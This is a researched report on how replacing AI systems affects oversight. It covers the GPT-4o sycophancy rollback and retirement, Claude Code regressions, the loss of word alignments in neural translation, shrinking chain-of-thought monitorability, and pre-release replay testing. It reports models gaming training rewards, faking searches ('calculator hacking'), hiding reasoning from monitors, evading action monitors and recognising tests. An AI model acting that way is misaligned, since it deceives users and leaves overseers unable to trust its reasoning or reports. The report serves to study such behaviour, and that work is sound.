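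Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to stop a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the user trial looks good. It also planned to let volunteers test models early, and said it would announce small updates along with their known limitations. The rule on testers' judgement matters most, because it would have applied to the April update. It will also delay some good releases, since testers can dislike a model because it is unfamiliar.

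Five weeks later OpenAI withdrew another update, to a smaller model called o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it. The update was meant to improve the length of responses, but automated monitoring, which already tracked flagged content, detected a rise in it. In April OpenAI had relied on users and staff to notice a problem it was not measuring.

### GPT-5 and the router

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default on 7 August 2025, after 451 days. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes the new design as a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chooses between them. The router bases its choice on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) explained that users would no longer have to pick the "right" model. Most users also lost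 access to GPT-4o.

On launch day the router failed for several hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the next day that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced. Altman did not say which model had answered users' questions, but presumably the fast model answered many that should have reached the reasoning model. The fault was in the router, not in either model, so testing each model separately would not have revealed it.

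Altman also said that OpenAI would adjust how the router chose models, show users which model was answering, and let Plus subscribers go back to GPT-4o. AiNews reported that within days ChatGPT had a menu with Auto, Fast and Thinking modes and optional access to older models. Manual choice also protects against router faults, because a user with a hard question can send it directly to the reasoning model.

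The router learns from users' preferences, from when they switch models, and from measured correctness. The first two signals carry some of the risk OpenAI took in April, since people may prefer a quick, agreeable answer to a better one. Using correctness as a signal counters this where OpenAI can measure it, but correctness is much harder to measure for personal advice than for arithmetic.

### What users said they had lost

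The router repair did not end the complaints, many of which came under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 13% described dependence on GPT-4o for work, and 27% described an emotional attachment. Of the 501 posts that described either, 309 described only attachment, 99 only dependence for work, and 93 both. One person wrote of a named companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," and another, who used GPT-4o as a creative partner in a business, called its removal without notice a huge blow.

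For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that 22,879 gave a reason for keeping the model. A post could count under two reasons. The last column below is an interpretation of Wu's categories.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support, a continuing relationship | 36.7% | Attachment |
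| Conversational style and quality of replies | 30.6% | Mostly tone |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% | Choice |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% | Capability, tone or both |
| Wider social or ethical value | 25.2% | Not a personal loss |
| Help with work or daily life, shared history | 11.4% | Habit |

No category in the table is purely about capability, but some posts in Lai's sample complained that GPT-5's work was less creative and less reliable. Neither researcher tested the two models on the same tasks, so these data cannot show whether those users were right.

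Both samples consist of people who chose to post under a protest hashtag. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, which averaged almost ten posts each. The figures describe the reasons of committed objectors and do not measure how many ChatGPT users minded the change. Wu also used one of OpenAI's own models, GPT-4o mini, to classify the posts and reported only preliminary checks of its reliability.

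Lai's results suggest that the way OpenAI made the switch added to the anger. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to make demands about users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%). Among the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced", 51.6% made such demands. Expressions of grief did not follow the same pattern. This is only an association, and 31 posts is a small sample. OpenAI did address the complaint about choice when it brought back GPT-4o as an option.

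Users called the newer models "robotic" and "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this claim with a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models and concluded that their empathy had not changed. OpenAI still accepted that some subscribers preferred GPT-4o's warmth, and adjusted the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in response. The two positions are compatible, since a model can recognise distress as well as its predecessor and still write in a flatter style.

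OpenAI had meant to remove some of what users missed. It listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance", compared with GPT-4o, among GPT-5's improvements. A developer that corrects such a fault should expect protests from the people most affected by it, so the volume of complaints doesn't show whether the correction was right. But a good reason for the correction doesn't resolve the complaints of people whose work had depended on the model. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which studied English and Japanese reactions to the switch, argues that regulators have limited time to control a model's behaviour before attachment to it spreads. OpenAI's reversal within a day gives that argument some support.

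### The retirement of GPT-4o

After OpenAI restored GPT-4o, users who chose it could still get answers from another model. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. These were the conversations in which users attached to GPT-4o cared most about which model answered.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that later models now had the warmth and creative support users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage probably counts free users, and if so it understates the preference for GPT-4o, because OpenAI had promised the option to paying subscribers. OpenAI had reported 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.1% of that would be 500,000 people, although the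 number on any one day is smaller.

OpenAI gave users two weeks' notice of GPT-4o's retirement, more than they had received in August, yet #Keep4o posts reached their highest level around the retirement. Some users tried to build their own versions of the model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Notice may still have helped. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites a study in which a warning before the end of an immersive AI interaction reduced feelings of loss, particularly among strongly attached users. Post counts measure campaigning rather than feelings of loss, and a deadline gives campaigners something to organise around. In May 2026 OpenAI gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3, both older models.

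According to Wu, OpenAI removed developers' access to the latest ChatGPT version of GPT-4o on 17 February. The newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024, before the 2025 updates. Nobody outside the company could then rerun tests on the version most of the protesters had been using, which made it harder for outside researchers to check claims that a successor was colder or less creative.

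### Unexpected changes in 2026

Several surprises that developers documented in 2026 came from settings and surrounding software. On 10 January, OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a question at two settings because users preferred faster answers. It also mistakenly shortened the thinking time at the "Extended" setting, which people choose when they want more thought. It restored that setting on 4 February.

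In a longer episode, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained for weeks. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, answered some of the criticism by pointing to changes in how much the model reasoned by default (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic later traced the complaints to three separate changes. The table combines the accounts in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), Willison (2026) and Anthropic's own report.

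| Date | Change | Purpose | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | Stop the screen from seeming frozen | Users found the results worse |
| 26 March | Old reasoning deleted after an hour's inactivity | Faster restarts | A bug kept deleting it on every turn, so Claude seemed forgetful; fixed on 10 April |
| 16 April | Instruction to write less | Shorter answers | Together with other prompt changes, it made the code worse; withdrawn on 20 April |

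The underlying models and the API had not changed, so anyone who tested Claude through the API would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic's staff and internal tests did not reproduce the problems at first either, because each change affected different users at different times and the reports looked like ordinary variation in feedback. In 2023, users who were sure that GPT-4 had declined cited a flawed test as proof, but the Claude Code users were right about the decline, even though the model was the same.

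The models also changed in ways nobody intended. Beginning with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI wrote in *Where the goblins came from* (2026) that no drop in test scores had revealed the habit. One "little goblin" in an answer could be charming, and the pattern became obvious only across several generations of models. OpenAI traced it to incentives in training. The habit was harmless, but a less visible one could have spread through successive models in the same way.

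Outside researchers found a more serious change. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a single model name that OpenAI can point at newer versions. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which reviewed research on such changes since 2023, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The name did not show whether the model was still the same. The review also notes that none of the earlier studies states how small a change its method could reliably detect. Without that figure, a study that finds no change may have used a method too coarse to detect one.

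## Oversight tools that stop working when the architecture changes

People noticed these changes in ChatGPT mostly by comparing its answers. Developers and auditors can also examine how a system reaches an answer, but the tools for this depend on the system's design. A new architecture can make them useless even as every quality score rises. This happened in machine translation in 2016, and something similar may now be happening with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

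### What the phrase table let people check

A phrase-based system builds its output from entries in the phrase table, so it can report which entry supplied each word. In "this is a small house", "this is" comes from the entry for *das ist* and "house" from the entry for *haus*. These links between source and output words are called a word alignment. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, treats the alignment as an explanation of the translation because it ties every output phrase to a place in the source.

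An engineer who saw an error could usually find its cause. The toy system's "a house is the" came from the stored probabilities for *das* and the weight on reordering, and an engineer could read both directly. If the cause was a bad entry, the engineer could delete it or lower its probability without retraining, and the change affected almost nothing except translations that had used the entry. The Japanese farewell that came out as "Episode 78" probably came from a bad entry.

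Inspection had limits even then. Nobody could read a full-sized table, so engineers mostly looked up an entry after something had gone wrong. The alignments used to build the table came from a program that made mistakes. And if a weight was at fault, correcting it affected the translation of every sentence.

A neural translator has no table of translations that people can inspect. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022), a tutorial, explains that a single trained system produces the translation directly from the source sentence, without computing word alignments. Each training sentence slightly changes numbers that all translations share. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, by Koehn and Knowles, adds a seventh challenge that it does not test, which is that the reasons for a word choice are "buried in large matrices of real-numbered values". It also became much harder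 to correct one error without side effects. In 2018, Google could remove a single doomsday "prophecy", but not the behaviour that produced it.

### Attention as a substitute for alignment

Attention looked like a replacement for word alignment because a grid of its weights over the source resembles one. To test this, Koehn and Knowles used fast-align, a statistical word-alignment program, to link the words of neural translations to the source. They then scored the attention weights against those links in two ways.

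Suppose a system translates *das Haus ist klein* as "the house is small", and fast-align links "house" to *Haus*. Two invented sets of attention weights for the word "house" would score as follows:

| *das* | *Haus* | *ist* | *klein* | Match score | Probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.10 |

The match score is 1 if the word that fast-align chose also has the highest attention weight, and 0 otherwise. The probability score is the weight on that word. Koehn and Knowles averaged both over all output words:

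| Other language | Match, into English | Match, out of English | Probability, into English | Probability, out of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 14.9% | 77.2% | 16.0% | 63.2% |
| Czech | 78.0% | 76.1% | 63.3% | 59.7% |
| Russian | 72.5% | 73.4% | 65.0% | 64.1% |

"Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation" prints a German–English example in which every attention weight seems to be one word off, although the translation is good. The paper offers no intuitive explanation. It calls the result an outlier but reports equally large mismatches with other training data. The problem could not have been predicted from the language pair, since attention matched the word alignments 77.2% of the time in the opposite direction. An overseer who relied on the German–English attention weights would have traced nearly every word to the wrong source word.

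In the other five directions, attention and fast-align still disagreed on about one word in four. Some of these disagreements are not errors by either method, because a network translating a verb may also need information about its subject and object. The more serious problem is that the encoder has already mixed information from the whole sentence into every source vector. A high weight on *Haus* shows that the decoder used the vector at that position, but not which words supplied the information in it.

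The scores also leave out any output word that fast-align could not link to the source. These probably include words the system added with no basis in the source, which an overseer most needs to check.

Errors in attention could also affect the translation itself. Facebook's 2017 system used attention to find the source word behind each placeholder, then looked that word up in a dictionary. If the weights were shifted by one position, as in the German–English system, this step would look up the neighbouring word.

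### Partial repairs

One repair, guided alignment training, trained attention to behave like an alignment by supplying word links from a program such as fast-align along with the training sentences. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* mentions it as a possible improvement. Another repair, "hard" attention, made the decoder pick out particular source words instead of spreading its weights. According to the 2019 survey, hard attention was often of limited use for translating finished text, because it usually had to move through the source in order, and languages order their words differently.

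The next change, to the Transformer, made the problem harder. A Transformer has several sets of attention weights in each of its many layers, so there is no single grid to read. Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2019), in *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment*, added an attention component that predicts the next word and can draw only on the source. For each word of a translation, they adjusted that component's attention weights to make the word more probable. The alignments were about as good as those of Giza++, a standard alignment program from the phrase-based era, on two public data sets.

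The added component and the adjustment restored something close to the old alignments, but the new ones mean something different. A phrase-based alignment records what the system did. The added component makes its own prediction, and the adjustment finds source words that fit a word already written, so it would presumably find some for an invented word too.

Companies with fixed product names also wanted to control particular words again. Terminology constraints offer two ways to do this. One makes the search accept only translations that contain a required term, which guarantees that the term appears, though perhaps in the wrong place. The other trains the network to copy terms that the user supplies with the source, which usually works but isn't guaranteed to. Neither method can correct errors that the listed terms don't cover.

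Source-contribution analysis, which divides the credit for each output word between the source sentence and the output words before it, came closest to showing what the network relied on. Its use is limited because results conflict on whether a low source share signals hallucination.

Tools that need only the source and the translation still worked after the replacement. Fast-align can link the words of any system's translation to the source, and so can a bilingual reader. Either can show that a word has no counterpart in the source, but not why the network wrote it.

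### Written reasoning in frontier models

Many frontier models write out their working, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers use other programs, often language models, to check it for signs of misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations called this monitoring a new opportunity for safety but warned that it was fragile.

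Their argument starts from the Transformer's design, in which information moves through the layers in one direction, from first to last, as the model produces text. A result from the last layer can reach the first layers only if the model writes it down and reads it back. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the written text.

A hypothetical model with 100 layers that needs ten layers for each step of a calculation can do ten steps before writing anything. A calculation of 50 dependent steps would take at least five passes through its layers, so the model would have to write at least four intermediate results in the text.

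This means models must write out some of their reasoning, but it doesn't guarantee that people can understand it. Korbak and colleagues think people usually can, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do. Models also often write out reasoning even when they don't need to. Monitors can use this text too, but training can change the tendency to write it.

A model's written reasoning can also reveal more than its answer. In this kind of training, developers reward the model for a good final answer and do not directly reward the reasoning for looking harmless. Some models have written things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which proposed a set of tests for how well models can be monitored, found that monitors reading the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only a model's actions. Frontier models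 could generally, but not perfectly, be monitored this way.

Korbak and colleagues list several developments that could end the ability to monitor a model by reading its reasoning, and three of them can happen without any change of architecture. Much more training that rewards only correct results might let the text drift away from plain language. Rewarding reasoning for being short, looking safe or being well styled could make it a less accurate record. Training aimed at the final answers could also affect the reasoning indirectly, since the same network writes both.

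New designs are a separate threat because they can let a model do more of its work without writing it down. Researchers have built models that pass internal vectors from one step to the next instead of words, and others, known as looped models, that run the same layers several times before writing anything. If the invented 100-layer model ran its layers four times per piece of text, it could do 40 steps between pieces, and the 50-step calculation would need only one written result. With eight runs it would need none, and the answers would look the same to users.

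The paper warns that even now, harmless-looking reasoning is weak evidence of safety when the task does not require written reasoning, because a model can do the harmful part internally. Some dangerous actions may need little reasoning.

### Models that write down less

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in December 2026 that this visibility was shrinking. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI had predicted the weakening in May, in a report based partly on 25 expert interviews and introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*

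One test measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) ("AI learns to do sums in its head and can dodge monitoring?"), a Chinese news report. The best earlier model had managed problems estimated to take about six minutes. Because the test used only maths problems, it shows how much reasoning can go unseen but not what a model would use it for.

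AISI also found that recent models were better at controlling the content of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over very long texts. It had no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour would need long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

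The developers' own results agree. OpenAI's documentation for Astra, quoted in the LessWrong post *astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

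Astra may also have a changed architecture. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a report by The Information that it is a looped Transformer. But a new design is not the only possible cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined pre-training, architecture and later training separately, and found that some architectural changes improved reasoning without visible text, as did lower perplexity in the pre-trained model.

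Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it one half has a perplexity of 2. Developers try to lower perplexity in every generation, because better prediction generally makes a better model. Further training with rewards, and training on text written by other models, could also increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls both of its measures imperfect proxies for how easily a monitor can catch a model, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

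Looped models raise a further problem for overseers because the length of their written reasoning is a doubtful guide to what extra loops do. Overseers might take long reasoning as a sign that a model is showing its work, and *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. But *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) ran two looped models at several loop depths on eight tasks, and on most tasks the amount of written text hardly changed with the number of loops. Across 32 comparisons between four and eight loops, changes in text length did not significantly track changes in how well a monitor did (rank correlation 0.25), though a sample of 32 could miss a modest link.

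Some of the people who issued the 2025 warning work for the companies building these models. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 paper and has warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored. The 2025 paper asked developers to test for monitorability and publish the results. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers file such reports with the AI Office.

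### Possible substitutes

Developers could try to keep the written reasoning informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) trained models directly for monitorability, which improved both models whose reasoning had already become less useful to monitors and models whose reasoning had not. The paper describes three ways monitoring can fail: the text lacks the information, the text contains the information but is unreadable, or the monitor misjudges clear text. It describes the first as the most acute because no monitor can recover what the text does not contain. It leaves open whether the gains survive further training or a model's attempts to evade monitoring, particularly as models get better at reasoning without text.

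Guided alignment training can make attention match a word alignment, but the encoder's vectors still carry information from the whole sentence. Similarly, training for informative written reasoning might improve what a monitor reads without stopping a capable model from doing much of its reasoning internally.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests that if readable reasoning disappears, another model could be trained to translate a model's internal reasoning into text that monitors can read. It also recommends testing what dangerous things a model can do without written reasoning.

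Anthropic has built a tool along these lines. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the model under study. One copy, V, takes an internal vector h and writes a description of it in words. The other, R, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards the pair for making this distance small:

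distance between h and R(V(h))

A description that leaves out important information makes the vector harder to rebuild, so the descriptions become more informative with training. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model had worked out that it was being tested but had not written this down. The researchers confirmed these findings with independent methods. Automated investigators that had the tool also did better than those without it at diagnosing a model whose makers had deliberately given it bad aims.

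The method turns a vector into a written description and then rebuilds the vector from that description, much like translating a Spanish message back into English to check it. But the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and it does not penalize a wrong detail that makes no difference to rebuilding the vector. The overseer cannot read the vector and so has no direct way to spot the error, like someone reading a fluent translation from a language they don't know. Independent confirmation is therefore important, and it takes far more work than reading a description.

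Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn a network's internal activity into text, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Fully explaining how a network works has proved harder, and the team now concentrates on safety work that could be useful within about 18 months.

Monitoring only a model's actions is the simplest fallback because it does not depend on the model's internals. But it is the weaker method in *Monitoring Monitorability*, and AISI found that in simulations, recent models got past such a monitor more often than earlier ones did.

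### How far the comparison holds

In both cases, overseers relied on something that nobody had built for oversight. Phrase tables existed to produce translations, and written reasoning became common because it made models better at hard tasks. Developers then had good reasons to adopt methods that needed less of either, and quality scores could not show the loss to oversight. In translation, substitutes took years to develop and mostly recovered approximations of what phrase tables had shown. That is a reason to expect the same of tools for reading a model's internal activity, though far more people now work on them, and Anthropic had monitors in use within months of publishing its method.

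A frontier model's written reasoning is a less complete record than a phrase table was, because the table entry actually produced the word, while the model's text may omit the part that mattered. Engineers could also remove a bad entry, whereas deleting a sentence from a model's reasoning does not remove the tendency behind it. In these respects, giving up readable reasoning would be a smaller loss for oversight than giving up the phrase table was. But reasoning in plain language can reveal a model's intentions, which no word alignment could.

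Machine translation lost its oversight tools in a single switch from phrase-based to neural systems, and a company could keep those tools by not switching. Keeping the Transformer would not preserve visible reasoning, because OpenAI found that better pre-training alone lets models do more without writing out their reasoning. The comparison therefore supports caution about new architectures but wrongly suggests that avoiding them would be enough.

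The old translator used the same entries whether or not anyone read its alignments. Korbak and colleagues warn that a capable model may learn that a monitor reads its reasoning and write something different as a result. An overseer of such a model has to ask whether the written reasoning is a true record as well as a complete one.

Losing the alignments made errors harder to trace after 2016, but a bilingual reader could still find them without knowing how the network had produced the translation. It is much harder to check the work of an AI agent that has spent a day alone on a company's software. The agent's actions may already have done harm by the time anyone reviews them, and the reviewer may not be able to tell from the finished code whether something is wrong.

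## Checking a replacement before and after release

A reviewer who cannot judge a new system's output on its own may still be able to compare it with the old system's output for the same request. Average scores are no substitute for this comparison, because a new system can score higher overall and still fail at requests the old one handled well.

### Counting negative flips

Suppose the old system answers 85% of requests correctly and its replacement answers 92%. A developer who runs both on the same requests can sort the results into four groups:

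| | New system right | New system wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old system right | 82% | 3% |
| Old system wrong | 10% | 5% |

The 3% are negative flips. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate over N test inputs as

NFR = (1/N) × Σ_i 1(new_i ≠ y_i and old_i = y_i)

Here y_i is the correct answer to input i, and new_i and old_i are the new and old systems' answers. The term 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

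Accuracy changes by the share of inputs fixed minus the share broken, so a replacement that fixes 10% of inputs and breaks 3% raises accuracy by 7 points. At a million requests a day, it fixes 100,000 and breaks 30,000. Total failures fall from 150,000 to 80,000, but three in eight of the remaining failures are on requests the old system handled correctly.

The two accuracy figures could not have shown this. A rise from 85% to 92% could come with no negative flips, or with 80,000 a day if the new system's errors all fall on requests the old one got right.

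Some flips are likely whenever two systems make different mistakes. Yan and colleagues therefore divide the flip rate by the rate expected if the two systems' errors were unrelated. In the example, the expected rate is 0.85 × 0.08 = 6.8%, so the actual rate of 3% is 44% of that.

In one test of flips, two copies of a network that labels photographs were trained on the same data from different random starting points. Each labelled 78.3% of the images correctly, but their results differed on 10.4% of them. If half of those differences went each way, replacing one copy with the other would cause new errors on 5.2% of the images without improving overall accuracy.

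### Users who have learned the old errors

Negative flips can do more harm than other errors because people adapt to the faults of a system they use often. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* with an online game in which paid workers judged whether objects were defective, with help from an AI adviser. For each object, a worker could accept the adviser's label or use a tool that was always right but earned nothing. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16.

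Marvin's labels were right 80% of the time, so a worker who always accepted them would earn 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object on average. To make money, a worker had to learn which objects Marvin mislabeled, such as blue squares.

Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Some workers already knew the errors that remained, for example that Marvin mislabelled only the small blue squares, and they did better than they would have without the update. For others, Marvin began to mislabel objects it had previously labelled correctly. These workers did worse than workers with no update because they had to relearn which objects Marvin got wrong.

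The researchers deliberately set a high penalty for wrong decisions, and a smaller one would have reduced the workers' losses. But the workers also learned immediately whether they had been right, which let them recover. People who rely on a translation seldom get that feedback, so the harm could last much longer outside the experiment.

Bansal and colleagues also measured compatibility, the share of the old system's correct answers that the new one still gets right. In the worked example this is 82/85, or 96.5%. They trained simple models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set improved performance in all six comparisons, but compatibility was only 40% to 76%. Penalizing new errors during training raised compatibility with little loss of accuracy at first, but further increases reduced accuracy more.

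An update can also be compatible for most people but disruptive for one group, such as doctors whose patients are mostly elderly. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) therefore adapted the penalty to each user, though the improvement varied widely between users.

### Training a replacement to avoid flips

Yan and colleagues' own method, focal distillation, trains the new network to give outputs close to the old one's, with more weight on images the old network labelled correctly. In their main setting, those images counted six times as much as the rest. The old network, ResNet-18, had an error rate of 30.24%. The table shows the results of replacing it with a retrained copy and with two larger networks. The last column can be calculated from the others.

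| Replacement | Training | New error rate | Negative flips | Old errors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 again | Usual | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% |
| ResNet-18 again | Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% | 2.12% |
| ResNet-50 | Usual | 25.85% | 4.89% | 9.28% |
| ResNet-50 | Focal distillation | 26.53% | 2.92% | 6.63% |
| DenseNet-161 | Usual | 22.86% | 4.03% | 11.41% |
| DenseNet-161 | Focal distillation | 23.83% | 2.56% | 8.97% |

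With the usual training, changing the design produced fewer flips than training the same design again, even after allowing for the larger networks' better accuracy. But a low flip rate is no evidence that replacing an architecture is as safe as a routine update, because the rate gives every error the same weight, and in translation the new errors were harder for readers to see.

Focal distillation cut flips by 64% for the retrained copy but by only 40% and 36% for the new designs. It also prevented some of the improvement. With ResNet-50, it avoided new failures on 1.97% of images but prevented fixes on 2.65%. This tradeoff is worthwhile only if a new failure does at least 1.3 times as much harm as an old one left unfixed.

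Averaging the outputs of 16 networks for both the old and new systems reduced flips further, to 1.64% for the change to ResNet-50, and also lowered the error rate. But the new system then had 409 million parameters instead of 25 million, which requires too much computation for a large service. *ELODI* (2022) tried to get the same benefit from a single network. It also points out that negative flips include mistakes the new system makes with high confidence, so a developer cannot find them all by checking only the uncertain answers.

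An update can cause errors on inputs that the old system handled correctly. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) shows that an update can also lose the old system's resistance to inputs that an attacker has altered to fool it.

All these experiments used systems that choose from fixed labels. A translation or a chatbot's answer has many acceptable forms, so counting flips requires judging whether each output is acceptable. The same system may also answer differently each time. If a chatbot gets a question right nine times in ten, there is a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) that it will be right on one run and wrong on the next, which would look like a negative flip even though the system hasn't changed. A developer should first compare the old system with itself to learn how many flips come from chance.

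### Replaying past requests

The old system's logs contain real requests and its answers to them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI uses such logs. The researchers take a past ChatGPT conversation, remove identifying details, cut it off after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies is a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave, which OpenAI can compare with real conversations after release.

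The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. In 13 cases, a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in seven.

The replay predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, its predictions were on average no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model. They were better than that assumption for eight of the 11 categories that changed substantially, which developers most need to know about. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between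 their test setup and the live service.

The same behaviour is also the best evidence for the method. It first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later ran an automated search on a replay for that release and found that it would have caught the behaviour before the release.

Replays also reduce the risk that a model behaves well because it recognises a test. A detector identified at least 98.9% of transcripts from ordinary test suites as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of replayed ones.

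Agents that use tools are harder to replay, because an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI has another model imitate the tools' responses. A judge shown a real run and an imitated one mistook the imitation for the real run 11.6% of the time when the imitation was basic. When the imitating model had access to the original run, the code and past tool responses, among other aids, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

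A replay can miss several kinds of error:

- **Rare failures.** If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including it.
- **New uses.** Old requests reflect what people asked of the old system. Someone who has learned that a translator garbles contracts may have stopped giving it contracts.
- **Later turns.** The replay stops after one reply, so it cannot show how a conversation develops as the user reacts to the new model.
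- **Errors the grader cannot see.** Some of the graders look for deception in the model's written reasoning, which newer models may leave out.

Williams and colleagues report error rates for whole categories, which can stay the same even when the errors occur on different requests. A developer could use the same data to count negative flips, the requests that the old system handled correctly and the new one gets wrong, because the log already includes the old system's replies.

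OpenAI now uses the replay in its pre-release safety review, alongside targeted tests and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's logs, so the researchers also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023–24. Forecasts from recent private data were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4, which is still accurate enough to help auditors decide what to investigate.

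### Tests for errors the old system could not make

A developer can find some of a new design's likely errors without any logs, by listing what the old design ensured and testing whether the replacement still does it. For the systems in this report, such a list might begin:

| The old design | Test for the replacement |
|---|---|
| The phrase-based search covered every source word | Translate long lists and count the missing items |
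| Unknown words stayed visible in the output | Use rare names and misspellings, and look for fluent substitutes |
| A dedicated translation network was unlikely to obey its input | Translate questions, commands and threats, and look for answers and refusals |
| A model had to write out long calculations | Set the same problems with no written working allowed |

These tests follow from how the systems work, so developers could write them before the new system has any users. They also remain useful for later versions of the new design.

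Tests based on a language model's design would not have caught calculator hacking, because nothing in the design suggests it. Williams and colleagues describe it as a new way of gaming the rewards used in training. Finding errors of this kind requires open-ended searches through real or replayed output.

### Staged rollout

A staged rollout tests the new system on requests that the pre-release tests left out. If the system in the worked example first receives 10% of a million daily requests, it will produce about 3,000 negative flips on the first day. A failure that affects one request in 10,000 will occur about ten times that day, but someone still has to recognise it.

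Developers should compare these users with people who are still on the old system on the same days. Comparing this month with last month can mislead, because Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more during one model's time in service than from one model to the next. Changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain part of that variation, which is another reason to keep the comparison group.

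The rollout is weakest as a check when the developer measures success by how much users like the system, as with the flattering GPT-4o update. The developer can learn more from it by sending a random sample of requests to both systems and paying qualified people to review the answers that differ in meaning. In translation the reviewers must be bilingual, which makes the check expensive, but reviewing only those answers limits the cost.

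### User reports

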